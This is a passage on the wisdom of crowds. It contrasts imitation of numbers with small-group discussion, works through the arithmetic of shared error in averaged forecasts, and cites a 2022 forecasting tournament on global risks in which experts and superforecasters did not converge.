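The difference most likely comes from what people could tell each other. Lorenz's students saw only numbers, so they could imitate one another, as committee members can when they vote in turn, but couldn't explain why a number was wrong. In Buenos Aires, someone could point out that the Eiffel Tower must be taller than a 50-storey building, or that a guess was absurd. The groups there also stayed separate, so one group's mistake didn't spread to the rest.

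If the forecasters in the earlier example see only each other's numbers and each moves halfway to the average, their spread falls from 15 points to 7.5, but the average stays 20 points too low. If discussion in small groups instead halves the shared error to 10 points, and the groups' answers vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, the averaging formula gives a typical error of about 11 points for the average of four groups. Averaging individuals who don't discuss the question leaves a typical error of at least 20 points, however many there are.

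Discussion can reduce a shared error only if someone in the group has a fact or an argument that the others lack. Someone is likely to have one when the group is estimating the height of a famous tower, but this is much less likely when it is estimating the risk of a harm that no AI system has yet caused. A 2022 forecasting tournament gave experts and superforecasters months to persuade each other, with cash prizes for accuracy. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the two groups would converge on good estimates of the major global risks, but the groups did not converge.
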